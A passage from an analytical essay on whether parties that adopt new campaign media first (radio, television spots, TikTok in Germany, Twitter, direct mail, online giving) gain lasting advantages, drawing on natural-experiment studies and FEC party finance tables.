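Eisenhower won easily, and Reeves later told Diamond and Bates that in such a landslide the spots "didn't make a goddamn bit of difference". He had urged the Republican National Committee to survey the spots' effect, but it refused because it wanted people to credit Eisenhower's charisma. Wisconsin Public Television's *The 30 Second Candidate* also states that Eisenhower would have won without them.

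The Democrats followed in 1956, one presidential election later. They set aside about $8 million to advertise Stevenson and their congressional candidates, but had trouble finding an agency because the large ones feared offending their clients, most of whom were Republicans. The party finally hired a small firm, Norman, Craig & Kummel, which borrowed half a dozen copywriters from other agencies. The Republicans' friends in advertising had given them an advantage that was hard to match, but the Democrats needed only about a year to get around it.

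In that campaign both parties bought five-minute programs, which cost about $10,000 each. A half-hour broadcast cost about $80,000, including compensation for the show it displaced. The Democrats also introduced the negative television ad. One ad replayed a 1952 spot in which Eisenhower promised to restore integrity to Washington, then showed Stevenson's running mate listing officials involved in scandals. The Republicans' earlier advertising had given the Democrats footage to use against them, a disadvantage that few pioneering firms face. The Republicans still outspent the Democrats on broadcasting, by $2.9 million to $1.8 million, and Eisenhower won another landslide.

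By the time John F. Kennedy ran against Richard Nixon in 1960, the Democrats had used television spots for two cycles, and any Republican edge from 1952 is hard to find. The Republicans still had experienced people in Nixon's in-house agency, which had a staff of fifty under Carroll Newton, who had bought Eisenhower's airtime, and included the producer of Nixon's successful 1952 broadcast. But a party benefits from such experience only if its next candidate is willing to use it, and Nixon mostly ignored his staff. One adviser complained that he had "reduced us all to clerks". Nixon made no paid television appearances between July 25 and October 25, and then his side spent about half a million dollars on election eve.

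The first Kennedy–Nixon debate was probably the most influential television of the 1960 campaign, but it gave neither side a lead in adopting the medium because both men appeared on the same free broadcast. Television viewers tended to think Kennedy had won, while radio listeners tended to think Nixon had. However, people chose whether to watch or listen, so the two audiences may have favored different candidates before the debate began.

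In 1964 the Democrats were ahead in advertising technique. President Lyndon Johnson's agency, Doyle Dane Bernbach, specialized in advertising that appealed to feelings instead of repeating a claim. The agency recruited Tony Schwartz, a New York sound recordist, and made the "Daisy" spot with him. In it, a small girl counts as she pulls the petals off a flower, and then a countdown ends in a nuclear explosion. Schwartz had tried the idea two years earlier in a radio piece that blended a child's counting with an atomic countdown. He considered Reeves's hard-sell method obsolete only twelve years after it had helped promote Eisenhower.

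Johnson's win is again weak evidence that the advertising worked, since he looked unbeatable anyway and the Republican advertising effort was in disarray. The Democrats also could not keep the technique to themselves, because Schwartz worked for himself and hundreds of candidates visited his studio over the next two decades.

### TikTok in Germany

In Germany, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) was the first of several rival parties to use TikTok on a large scale. TikTok does not accept paid political advertising, so a party with more money can't just buy a bigger audience, as the Republicans did on television in 1956. By the February 2025 election, every party in the Bundestag, the national parliament, was campaigning on TikTok, which had about 23 million German users (Bösch and Geusen, *Swipe, Like, Vote*, 2025).

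The AfD had dominated social media in all the recent elections before that one, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the center-left Social Democrats (SPD). It did so largely by posting in volume. In January 2025 the investigative outlet VSquare reported on research that found the party and its supporters could produce up to 2,000 original posts a day, hoping a few would spread widely. The party's leader, Alice Weidel, had more TikTok followers than any other German politician.

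Whether rivals caught up with the AfD on TikTok depends on the measure. From the start of 2025 to election day, the Left party (Die Linke) collected 14.1 million likes, the SPD 7.7 million and the AfD just over 7 million, according to figures from the Bundeswehr University Munich that the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung cites. But Polaris Research's *Love, Loathing, and Loyalty*, which covers more than 20,000 videos, ranks the AfD first in plays, with 171 million. A hashtag study described in the University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* also found that the other parties could not match the AfD. The Greens, for instance, were almost absent from TikTok and concentrated on Instagram.

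These findings can all be true, because scrolling past a video may count as a play, while liking it takes some enthusiasm. The Left seems to have overtaken the AfD in winning approval for its posts, while the AfD's posts were still seen more.

The followers the AfD had accumulated on TikTok did not guarantee it the most popular videos. In mid-January Weidel led in followers, but Heidi Reichinnek of the Left already led in likes among individual politicians. TikTok shows people many videos from accounts they don't follow, so a latecomer can find an audience without building a list of followers. A campaign's own contact list protects an early starter much better, because a rival can't use it to write to supporters.

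Other parties could match the AfD's posting volume more easily than its audience. Polaris Research found that the SPD posted more than any other party, yet the AfD got more plays. Users responded with affection and loyalty to parties at the ends of the political spectrum, including the AfD and the Left, and with rejection to centrist parties. If that is right, part of the AfD's advantage came from its place on the political spectrum, which would explain why the Left could match it despite starting late while the SPD could not do so by posting more. Rodeck (2025), in *#politics*, attributes the AfD's dominance to volume and emotional messages, and the Left's success to authentic videos about social justice.

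Young people's votes followed a similar pattern. Among voters aged 18 to 24, the Left won about 25%, up 17 percentage points since 2021, and the AfD 21%, up 14 points, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Digitalisiert politisiert polarisiert*. The parties' success on Instagram and TikTok would have predicted this group's vote very well, according to the same study. This doesn't show that social media won them votes, since people who already like a party are more likely to watch and like its videos. Gattermann and Tulin (2025) argue in *Mit TiKTok zum Wahlerfolg* that the AfD benefits from TikTok only to a limited extent.

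These cases give mixed support to David Karpf's theory that the party out of power innovates more. The AfD was in opposition, and by 1952 the Republicans had been out of the White House for twenty years. But the Republicans also led on radio in 1924, when they held the presidency. Losing does seem to have changed candidates' minds about new technology, as with Dewey after 1948 and Stevenson after 1952.

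Measured against the two-cycle test, the three media compare as follows.

| Medium | First mover | Adoption lead | Did an edge outlive the rival's adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Republicans, 1924 | Four years, or one presidential election | No sign of one. The Republicans bought more time in 1932 and 1936, but the Democrats were short of money |
| Television spots | Republicans, 1952 | Four years, or one presidential election | No sign of one by 1960 |
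| TikTok in Germany | AfD, before the 2025 campaign | Unclear, but it covered several elections | Too early to tell. In 2025 the Left led in likes and the AfD in plays; the test falls in early 2029 |

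## Natural experiments on the arrival of a new medium

Who gets a new medium first often depends on accidents, such as hills that block a radio signal or a regulator that stops licensing television stations shortly before an election. Researchers can then compare people who had the medium with similar people who did not, in the same year and with the same parties on the ballot.

Suppose television reaches East County between two elections but not neighboring West County. The Republican share of the vote rises from 48% to 54% in East County and from 47% to 51% in West County. The national mood affected both counties, so subtracting West County's rise from East County's removes it and leaves a television effect of 2 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the Republican share would have risen by the same amount in both counties without television. If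 television companies built their first stations near growing suburbs that were already turning Republican, that trend explains some of the 2 points.

The method also measures the combined effect of everything on the new medium. If Republican ads moved the vote 3 points one way and Democratic ads moved it 3 points back, the researcher would find no effect. A 2-point effect might come from clever early ads or from a station owner who favors one side. Most natural experiments therefore measure the effect of public exposure to a medium or of controlling it, and few studies isolate a campaign's gain from using it early.

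### Television and the 1952 election

*The Effect of Television upon Voting Behavior in Iowa* (Simon and Stern, 1955) comes closest to testing whether the Republicans' lead in television spots won them votes. It compares Iowa counties that could receive television in 1952 with counties that could not because the federal broadcasting regulator had frozen the construction of new stations. Counties without television would normally be remote and have different politics, but the freeze made the two groups comparable. Simon and Stern counted a county as low in television if fewer than 20% of its families owned a set.

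Simon and Stern found no effect of television on the parties' vote shares or on turnout. If Eisenhower's television ads had won many votes, counties with television should have swung further towards him than counties without it.

This evidence is thin because it covers one state and one election. The set ownership figures came from a survey taken about a year after the campaign. Viewers saw Stevenson's speeches as well as the Republican spots, and a station at Ames carried sixteen broadcasts for each major party. The study could easily have missed a small Republican edge, though it was less likely to miss a large one.

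The social scientist James March suggested to Simon and Stern that television might have replaced other media instead of adding to them. They agreed that their evidence fit this idea just as well. If March was right, voters with television heard about as much campaigning as voters without it, but from a different source.

Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, later found support for March's idea across the whole country. Television reached some American cities more than ten years before others. Turnout fell after it arrived, most of all in midterm congressional elections. People with a television read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio, both of which carried more news about those races than television did. A party that moves early to a new medium may therefore find an audience there that knows less about politics than it used to. Lower turnout helps one party only if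 more of the other party's supporters stay at home, so Gentzkow's result doesn't show which party, if any, benefited.

### Control of what a medium carries

Radio in Germany gives the clearest evidence that control of a medium matters separately from early use. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses large differences in radio reception between areas to estimate how broadcasts affected support for the Nazi party. While the democratic government controlled radio and broadcast political news favorable to itself, the Nazis gained support more slowly in areas with access to radio.

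Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and the Nazis took over the broadcasts. Radio had hurt them before, but it helped them in the campaign for Germany's last competitive election, on March 5.

Only about five weeks passed between Hitler's appointment and the vote, too little time for the technology, the audience or the Nazis' experience in broadcasting to change much. But the Nazis now had the power to decide what went on the air. The previous government had largely kept them off the radio, so they could not have been first movers.

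The March 1933 election was far from fair, and the Nazis arrested and attacked their opponents. But this repression would distort the comparison only if it was worse, or worked better, in the areas with good reception. Controlling the radio did not guarantee that the Nazis could persuade listeners. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts after 1933 encouraged anti-Semitic acts in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and discouraged them in places without one.

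Twitter, now called X, launched in 2006 and had few users until March 2007, when it put up screens at South by Southwest, a film, music and technology festival in Austin, Texas, and let people join by text message. *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compares the home counties of people who followed the festival's account and joined Twitter that month with the home counties of followers who had joined earlier. Both groups of counties had residents interested in the festival, but only the first got a large early boost in Twitter use.

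A 10% increase in a county's Twitter users lowered Donald Trump's vote share by an estimated 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. Twitter had no detectable effect on presidential elections before 2016 or on House and Senate races, including those held on the same days as Trump's elections.

Twitter's negative effect on Trump's vote is surprising, because he was its most prominent political user and his 2016 digital director, Brad Parscale, named Facebook and Twitter as the reason the campaign won. Fujiwara and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be right. Trump's tweets may have put off moderate voters, or users may have seen mostly criticism of him. In 2016 and 2020, tweets that mentioned Trump were 70% more likely to lean Democratic than Republican. Both explanations fit surveys showing that the voters who moved were mainly independents and moderates.

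Parscale could still be right. The study compares counties with more and fewer Twitter users, so it can't detect an effect that reached every county equally. If Trump's tweets set the agenda for television news across the country, for example, he might have gained votes everywhere but lost a few of them where Twitter was popular.

The estimate also depends on the method. Fujiwara and colleagues cite unpublished work by Rotesi (2019), who used transfers of basketball players with Twitter accounts between cities to estimate the platform's effect and found that social media hurt the Democrats in the presidential elections of 2008 to 2016. They object that Rotesi reports only a combined result for the three elections, which makes it impossible to check whether the cities already voted differently before Twitter existed. Their own measure passes that check, because the number of people who joined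 Twitter during the festival is unrelated to a county's presidential results as far back as 1924, after allowing for other differences between counties. That makes their result more convincing, although it applies to one platform and one unusual candidate.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, lifted its ban on Trump and changed which posts users see most. Many critics argued that these changes moved the platform to the right. If so, the sale changed a party's standing on Twitter regardless of what that party had learned from using it since 2007. The estimates stop at 2020, so they can't show whether the effect on votes also changed direction, as it did in Germany.

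### Newcomers and established politicians

The advantage of incumbents in American elections grew from 1 or 2 percentage points in the 1940s to between 8 and 10 in the 2000s. Television spread over the same period, and incumbents appear on the news more than challengers, so many people suspected that television had caused the increase.

Voters near state borders make it possible to test whether television coverage protects incumbents. Many of them watch stations based in the neighboring state, where the news covers that state's governor and senators and largely ignores their own. If coverage does protect incumbents, incumbents should do worse among these voters. Ansolabehere, Snowberg and Snyder (2006), in *Television and the Incumbency Advantage in U.S. Elections*, made this comparison for races for governor and the Senate from the 1950s to the 1990s. The effect was small, had no consistent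 direction and was not statistically significant.

The study measures exposure to news coverage. It doesn't measure advertising very well, because a campaign can buy time on a station across the border if enough of its voters watch it. The result is still evidence against the idea that local television gave established politicians a lasting advantage with voters.

House members may be an exception. Prior (2006), in *The incumbent in the living room*, concluded that the growth of television contributed to the rise in their incumbency advantage during the 1960s. Incumbents received favorable coverage throughout their terms, and their campaigns usually had more money than their challengers'. Television most affected voters with less education, because it gave them news that took less effort to follow. In districts with local television, these voters knew more about the incumbent and were more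 likely to vote for him or her.

Both findings can be true, because voters tend to know less about their House member than about their governor and so can learn more about the House member from television. But districts with their own television stations also tend to be more urban, so the comparison across state borders is easier to trust.

Any candidate can open a social media account, while television editors choose whom to cover. *Social Media and Political Contributions* (Petrova, Sen and Yildirim, 2020) studies this difference, and is the only one of these natural experiments that follows campaigns as they adopt a technology. It compares the donations that 1,834 candidates for Congress who were on Twitter by 2014 received each week before and after they opened their accounts.

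A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, since a candidate may open an account in the same week as a burst of fundraising calls. Petrova and colleagues therefore asked whether donations rose more in states where people used Twitter more. In simplified form, they estimated:

Donations = β₁ × (on Twitter) + β₂ × (on Twitter × Twitter use in the state) + an effect for each politician in each month

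The last term means that the researchers compared weeks within one month for one politician, which removes the effects of talent, party and the stage of the race. β₁ includes the effect of anything else that politicians tend to do when they join, wherever they are. β₂ is the extra gain in states with more Twitter use, which the researchers attribute to Twitter. Most of their analysis counts only donations below $1,000, since larger donors may have motives such as lobbying.

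Joining the platform raised weekly donations by 2.9% more in a high-use state than in a low-use state in 2009, and by 22.8% more in 2014. Politicians who had never been elected to Congress accounted for the gain, with differences of 4.7% in 2009 and 41.4% in 2014. For those who had been elected before, the estimate was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Petrova and colleagues think that Twitter helped mainly by introducing candidates to people who had not heard of them, and their detailed results support this. The extra money came from first-time donors, mostly in the candidate's own state, while previous donors gave no more than usual. House candidates gained, but Senate candidates, who are usually better known, did not. Politicians who were already on Facebook when they joined Twitter also had no measurable gain, although that group was small.

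The main threat to the result is that politicians in high-use states might have done something else in the same week that politicians in low-use states did not. Petrova and colleagues checked twelve kinds of campaign spending, television advertising, news coverage and mentions on blogs, and found no matching jump in any of them. They could not observe digital advertising separately, but spending on it should have appeared in the campaigns' accounts.

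The true fundraising gain could be larger than the estimate. Campaigns don't have to name a donor until that person has given more than $200 in a cycle, so the records probably miss many small donors, who are the most likely to give after reading a tweet.

Established politicians can also profit from social media, but the gains seem to go to a few of them. In *The Returns to Viral Media*, Boken, Draca and colleagues matched daily Twitter activity with daily donations for members of Congress in 2019 and 2020. Small donations rose with the number of likes a member received, but the returns were so concentrated that the researchers describe a "winner-takes-all" market. The study's 2025 version finds that the increase came disproportionately from counties where many people used Twitter, which makes it less likely that fame from another source explains it.

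By then an account was no longer unusual, and members differed in how much attention they attracted. This change from the earlier period fits the distinction between copyable tools and accumulated assets, since anyone can open an account but a large, enthusiastic audience is hard to copy. But the German parties' experience on TikTok suggests that even an audience of followers may give only modest protection.

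### How long the gains last

The table gives Petrova and colleagues' estimates of the extra donations that an average politician accumulated by joining Twitter in a high-use state instead of a low-use one.

| Extra donations | At 2009 levels of Twitter use | At 2014 levels of Twitter use |
|---|---|---|
| Per week, during the first month | $44 | $350 |
| Total for the first month | $124 | $976 |
| Per week, after the first month | $33 | $304 |
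| Total after eight weeks | $294 | $2,565 |
| Total by election day, if the later weekly gain continues | $857 | $7,728 |

The first month covers only 2.79 weeks on average because politicians rarely join on the first day of a month. On average, they join about 25 weeks before election day.

For a House candidate who had never won before, the 2014 totals equal 1% to 3.1% of all the money the candidate raised over the two-year cycle. That is a useful sum for a few minutes' work, but it would rarely decide a race.

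The weekly gain was already slightly smaller after the first month. The effect after the eighth week cannot be determined from these data, because new candidates' spending then also began to differ between high-use and low-use states, so the comparison no longer isolates Twitter. The last row of the table is therefore an upper limit based on an assumption. Eight weeks is also a very small part of the four years that an advantage would have to last after the rival adopted the technology too.

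The gains in the table are about nine times as large at 2014 levels as at 2009 levels because the gap between high-use and low-use states was much wider by 2014. Petrova and colleagues estimated one effect of Twitter use on donations and applied it to that gap in each year. They did not estimate separate effects for early and late joiners, so the table is not evidence that moving early was a mistake. Their comparison also covers only the weeks around the opening of an account, so it would miss any gain from followers that a politician who joined in 2009 might have collected over the next five years.

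The study also compares politicians with themselves a few weeks earlier, not with their opponents. It shows that using the technology brought in money, the second link in the claim about early adopters, but it can't show what happened to the gain once the opponent joined too. Two candidates' efforts to win votes would probably cancel out, at least partly. But the two parties draw on largely separate donors, so both candidates could raise more money without either gaining an edge.

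The spread of Twitter is the best example here of an early start that lasted. Counties where 10% more people joined during the 2007 festival still had about 5% more Twitter users in 2014 and 2015, after allowing for other differences between counties. The number who had joined before the festival made no difference. Fujiwara and colleagues attribute the lasting gap to network effects among neighbors.

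That lead lasted well over four years, but it belonged to places and to the company, and neither party created it. The Democrats benefited in 2016 and 2020 because of what users posted about Trump. If those users had preferred him, the same early start would have helped the Republicans.

The first-time donors whom new candidates found on Twitter are a more promising source of lasting advantage, because they join the campaign's own donor list. Only long runs of financial records can show whether such a list keeps its value for years and whether a rival can build an equally good one.

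## Party accounts and the Republican lead in direct mail

The two parties' own accounts are the longest-running records of this kind. They cover decades when mail was the best way to ask small donors for money, and for nearly all of that time the Republicans raised far more than the Democrats.

### How a fundraising letter pays

A campaign with no donors starts by renting a list of names, perhaps from a magazine whose readers are likely to sympathize, and writes to everyone on it once. Fundraisers call this prospecting. It usually loses money, but everyone who gives is added to the campaign's own list, called the house list. The campaign writes to those people repeatedly because they are much more likely to give than strangers.

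The table works through an invented case in which each letter costs $0.40 and the average gift is $25.

| | Prospecting | House list, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 100,000 | 4,000 (four to each of 1,000 donors) |
| Cost | $40,000 | $1,600 |
| Replies | 1,000 (1%) | 400 (10%) |
| Income | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Net | −$15,000 | +$8,400 |

The campaign loses $15,000 to find 1,000 donors, or $15 per donor. If they all stay on the list, it recovers the loss in about 21 months and is $18,600 ahead after four years. But donors die, move or lose interest. If a quarter of them drop out each year, the campaign takes just over two years to recover the loss and is only about $8,000 ahead after four.

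In its first year this campaign spends $41,600 to raise $35,000. Its receipts alone would make it look healthy. Party accounts can mislead in the same way, because the parties are usually compared by receipts.

The example also shows that a rival can build its own house list if it spends enough. At $15 a donor, a party would have to risk $15 million to recruit a million donors, though it would eventually get the money back. So if one party's lead in direct mail lasted for decades, either the other party didn't make the investment or it got a lower return on it. The cost per donor rises as a party runs out of sympathetic strangers to write to. If 0.8% of them reply instead of 1%, each new donor costs $25.

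### The Republicans' early start

Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator from Arizona, began collecting supporters' names during his first Senate race in 1952 and had about 50,000 by 1956. When he ran for president as a conservative in 1964, the wealthy northeastern donors who usually paid for Republican campaigns gave him almost nothing. His campaign sent 15 million letters and raised $5.8 million from 650,000 people, according to *Empire of Direct Mail* (Moriyama, 2022). Richard Nixon's 1960 campaign had attracted about 40,000 individual donations. Gifts of $500 or more made up 28% of the Republicans' income in 1964 and 69% of the Democrats'.

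Goldwater lost in a landslide but left a list of 221,000 contributors. Richard Viguerie, who had been raising money for a conservative youth group, went to the office of the clerk of the House of Representatives, where anyone could read the names of people who had given Goldwater $50 or more. The office did not allow photocopying, so Viguerie and several women he had hired copied 12,500 names and addresses by hand. By 1978 his firm had 300 employees and kept magnetic tapes with the details of about 15 million people it thought likely to give to conservative causes.

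Moriyama shows that plenty of others were already using political direct mail, which Viguerie claimed to have pioneered. The Republican National Committee (RNC) started a program for small donors in 1962. Ray Bliss, its chairman after the Goldwater defeat, expanded the program until letters brought in 82% of the money the committee raised.

Some Democrats also saw the potential of direct mail. In 1967 Senator George McGovern telephoned Viguerie and asked him to raise money for his re-election. Viguerie refused because of McGovern's politics, and McGovern found another fundraiser. Morris Dees, who had built one of the largest direct mail businesses outside New York and Chicago, ran the mail for McGovern's 1972 presidential campaign. Dees invited 22,000 past donors to join a club and give $10 a month. The club had almost 10,000 members by January 1972, and more than 90% of them kept up their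 payments. McGovern's staff estimated that the whole campaign raised between $20 million and $25 million, mostly from small donors.

McGovern raised more than the RNC had in 1976, when it had $19 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican Bill Brock left a profound mark on American politics*. He alone had matched the Republicans' head start in under two years, but he lost 49 states and his organization closed. In 1977 and 1978, all the Democratic Party's committees together raised $26.4 million, not much more than he had, despite several years of high inflation.

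A 1974 law passed after the Watergate scandal made small donors more valuable by limiting a person's gifts to $1,000 per candidate in each election and $20,000 a year to a national party committee. Democrats championed the law, but Republicans had better lists of people who gave $15 or $25. One conservative said the law's real effect was "to increase the power of one man—Viguerie".

Bill Brock, a former senator, became chairman of the RNC in 1977 and recruited small donors on a much larger scale. The committee's funds reached $45 million in 1980. State parties imitated him. The Massachusetts Republicans modeled their rebuilding from 1980 to 1987 on Brock's RNC, including its direct mail, as their chairman, Natsios, recalls in *On Being a Republican in Massachusetts*. The Democrats had other priorities, having spent much of the 1970s changing how they chose presidential candidates. *The Transformation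 in American Politics* (1986), by the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, titled its account of their national party "Rules Before Resources".

### The gap, cycle by cycle

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, collects the accounts of party committees. The table's figures up to 1998 come from FEC (1999). Those for 2000 and 2002 come from the FEC's *National Party Federal Financial Activity Through the End of the Election Cycle* for the Democrats and *National Party Financial Activity Through the End of the Election Cycle* for the Republicans. The last row comes from the FEC's *Party Financial Activity Summarized for 2004 Election Cycle* (2005).

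The receipts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and include national, state and local committees. The last column counts only each party's three national committees, for which the later tables go back to 1989. All figures are "hard money", meaning gifts within the legal limits.

| Cycle | President's party | Democrats | Republicans | Republican dollars per Democratic dollar | National committees only |
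|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–78 | Democratic | 26.4 | 84.5 | 3.2 | – |
| 1979–80 | Democratic | 37.2 | 169.5 | 4.6 | – |
| 1981–82 | Republican | 39.3 | 215.0 | 5.5 | – |
| 1983–84 | Republican | 98.5 | 297.9 | 3.0 | – |
| 1985–86 | Republican | 64.8 | 255.2 | 3.9 | – |
| 1987–88 | Republican | 127.9 | 263.3 | 2.1 | – |
| 1989–90 | Republican | 85.7 | 205.3 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 1991–92 | Republican | 177.7 | 267.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
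| 1993–94 | Democratic | 139.1 | 245.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1995–96 | Democratic | 221.6 | 416.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1997–98 | Democratic | 160.0 | 285.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1999–2000 | Democratic | 275.2 | 465.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2001–02 | Republican | 217.2 | 424.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2003–04 | Republican | 683.8 | 784.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The Republican lead peaked in 1981–82 and shrank over the next ten years, but then it stopped shrinking. In the decade after 1992, the Republicans raised between $1.70 and $2 for every dollar the Democrats raised.

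The Democrats closed most of the fundraising gap in the second half of 2004. By the end of June, the Republican national committees had raised $381 million in the cycle and the Democratic ones $230 million. From July to December, the Democrats raised $351 million and the Republicans $251 million, according to *National Party Finances, 2004 Election Cycle*. The Democratic National Committee raised $2 million more than the Republican National Committee over the whole cycle, though the Republicans' committee for House races still raised twice as much as its Democratic counterpart.

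The Republicans recovered some of their lead in 2005–06, when their national committees raised $511.3 million to the Democrats' $392.1 million. The Democratic committees were ahead, by $191.3 million to $186.2 million, after the first 13 months of the 2007–08 cycle, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Party Committees Rise for Democrats and Decline for Republicans*. So 2004 is a fair date for the end of the Republicans' large advantage, but they did not fall behind until about 2007.

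The Republican lead lasted at least two full election cycles from the Democrats' adoption of direct mail, for any plausible date of adoption. It is hard to say when the Democratic committees began mailing at scale, because the accounts don't separate gifts that came by post. If they started with McGovern's campaign, the two cycles ended in November 1974, and the Republicans were still far ahead in the later 1970s. If they started in 1983–84, when Democratic receipts rose by 150%, the two cycles ended in November 1986, and the Republicans raised $3.90 for every Democratic dollar in the second cycle. If they started as late as 1987, the two cycles ended in 1990, when the ratio was still 2.4 overall and 4.1 for the national committees.

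The Republicans therefore had a lasting lead in money. It is much less clear that they had it because they started early.

### What else could explain the lead

Republican voters were better off on average, which must have helped. But if wealth were the main cause, the Republicans should also have led in the largest gifts. Until 2002 the national parties could accept "soft money", unlimited gifts that they could spend on overheads and on advertising about issues but not directly on electing federal candidates. In 2000 the Democrats raised $245 million in soft money and the Republicans $250 million. Nearly the whole Republican lead was in hard money, where a long list of modest donors counts for most. (Hard money also included gifts of up to $20,000 a year, so wealth can't be ruled out.)

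Holding the presidency doesn't explain the lead either, because the Republicans were ahead in all six cycles under Democratic presidents. If anything, being out of power seems to help. The Republicans extended their lead while Jimmy Carter was president, and the Democrats made up most of their lost ground under Ronald Reagan and the two Bushes. This fits David Karpf's theory that the party out of power has more reason to innovate, but the pattern may have more to do with what makes people answer letters.

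Viguerie's letters worked by making people angry or afraid, and Moriyama judges them more profitable than the hopeful appeals that liberals tended to send. Once a conservative was president, Viguerie's readers had less to be angry about. Fewer replied, and those who did gave less. In 1985, despite his early start and his millions of names, he laid off most of his staff and sold his magazine, and eight creditors sued him for $2.3 million. The RNC had similar but milder trouble. Its receipts at one point in the 1987–88 cycle were $61.6 million, down from $75.2 million at the same point four years earlier, and its spokeswoman blamed a poor response to letters sent in early 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GOP Leads Democrats in Fund-Raising*.

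A third possibility is that the Democrats needed small donors less than the Republicans did. They held the House for forty years until 1995, so interest groups had good reason to support them, and rich supporters and labor unions had long paid for their campaigns. Moriyama thinks liberals were slow to take up direct mail partly because they were complacent. I find this persuasive as an explanation of why the Democrats didn't catch up sooner, but the Republicans' early start may also have mattered.

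The 2002 campaign finance law banned soft money for the national parties, which makes the narrowing of the Republican lead between 2000 and 2004 harder to interpret. A rich Democrat who had been giving $100,000 in soft money could now give the party at most $25,000 a year, all of it hard money. The receipts in the table leave out the soft money gifts but include the hard money ones that replaced them. In 2000 the Republican national committees raised 1.7 times as much hard money as the Democratic ones, but 1.33 times as much when soft money is included. By early December 2004 the ratio was 1.09. More than half of the apparent narrowing could therefore come from the change in what the accounts included. The FEC noted that gifts of the maximum size made up a larger share of hard money than before and small gifts a smaller share, even though small gifts had grown considerably.

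But some of the catching up was real. The Democratic national committees raised about $120 million more in 2004 than in 2000, soft money included, while the Republican ones raised only about $20 million more. Leftover money from the two presidential candidates' primary campaigns doesn't explain the difference, since it added nearly the same amount to each side. According to *Party Success in a Hard Money World*, the DNC and the RNC had each found more than a million new donors by June 2004. Some of the Democrats' new money came over the internet, but Viguerie told NonProfit PRO's *Political Direct Marketing 2004* that the Republican advantage "has basically been erased" by Democratic success with direct mail. He also complained that conservative groups were not doing enough professional targeting. He sold that service, which gave him a reason to exaggerate, though he may also have been reluctant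 to admit that the other side had learned his trade.

### How much the early start was worth

The names that Goldwater collected can't have done much for the Republicans by the time their lead was largest, because a house list shrinks unless someone keeps paying to add new donors. If a quarter of donors drop out each year, a list of 221,000 people in 1964 shrinks to about 5,000 by 1977. A drop-out rate of 10% would leave 56,000, which is still tiny for a party that raised $84.5 million in the next two years.

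The Republicans probably did carry over experience from the 1960s, along with a party leadership that accepted losing money on a first mailing. Both are easier to copy than a mailing list. McGovern's campaign copied them quickly, but his party then let the advantage go. The Republican lead looks to me more like the result of twenty years of steady investment, against an opponent who invested much less, than a reward for starting first. An early start may still have made that investment easier, since the profits from old donors pay for finding new ones.

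The supply of donors also seems to have limited the lead. Republican receipts peaked at $297.9 million in 1983–84 and did not pass that figure again until 1995–96, despite inflation, while Democratic receipts grew. This pattern roughly fits two donor lists growing toward a limit, with the longer Republican list reaching it first. The limit can't have been fixed, however, because Republican receipts rose by 70% in the cycle after the party won control of Congress in 1994.

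### Did the money win votes?

In 1982, with their largest money advantage in the series, the Republicans lost 26 House seats. The Democrats kept their House majority in every election from 1978 to 1992, although the Republican committees outraised them each time. The Republicans might have done worse without the money, and in 1982 they were the president's party during a recession.

The accounts suggest that a big lead in receipts might move few votes partly because the law limits what a party may give a candidate and what it may spend in coordination with one, for example on the candidate's advertisements. The table shows the total of these two kinds of direct support in millions of dollars, based on the FEC figures.

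| Cycle | Republican receipts per Democratic dollar | Republican support for candidates | Democratic support for candidates | Republican support per Democratic dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–78 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 1981–82 | 5.5 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1985–86 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| 1989–90 | 2.4 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| 1993–94 | 1.8 | 23.2 | 23.3 | 1.0 |

In 1985–86 the Republicans took in almost four times as much money as the Democrats but gave their candidates less than twice as much support. By 1993–94 the two parties' direct support was level, and in 1994 the Republicans won the House for the first time in four decades.

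The limits help to explain this, because once a party has spent the maximum in the races it cares about, it can't give those candidates more money directly. The Democrats could reach that point with far less than the Republicans raised. The rest of the Republican money went on staff, state parties and more letters. Some of it may have won votes slowly. According to the Ashbrook Center's *1978 GOP Sets Stage for Reagan*, for instance, Brock's RNC began investing heavily in state legislative races in 1978, partly to train future candidates and partly because the legislatures would redraw congressional districts after the 1980 census.

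The difference in direct support was modest even at its height. The Republicans' extra $14.9 million in 1981–82 comes to about $32,000 for each of the 468 House and Senate seats normally at stake in a cycle. The party concentrated its money on close races, so candidates in those races would have received more, up to the legal limit.

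## Contribution records and the Democratic lead in online giving

By 2007, the Republicans had lost their large lead in party fundraising. Democrats were building a lead in small online donations, and nearly twenty years later they still have it.

### One payment system for a whole party

Two friends founded ActBlue in Massachusetts in 2004 to process online donations to Democrats. It is a nonprofit separate from the party. Each campaign gets its own donation pages, but all the pages run on one system, so a donor who saves a card number while giving to one candidate can give to any other with a single click. Candidates can also raise money jointly and split the proceeds. By June 2019 nearly 7 million donors had saved their details, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2019).

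ActBlue benefits from network effects because a campaign that joins today can reach millions of people with saved cards, none of whom it had to recruit. For example, a woman in Ohio who gave $10 to a local House candidate through ActBlue last year might see a Texas Senate candidate make a speech that she likes. If that candidate also uses ActBlue, she can give in seconds. If she had to find her card and fill in a form, she might not bother.

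The Republican strategist Josh Holmes told the Center for Public Integrity that he thought Senator Lindsey Graham would have raised at least $10 million from his angry 2018 speech defending Brett Kavanaugh, then a Supreme Court nominee, if Republicans had had a shared donation platform. The figure is a guess, and Holmes wanted Republicans to adopt such a platform.

### From McCain to WinRed

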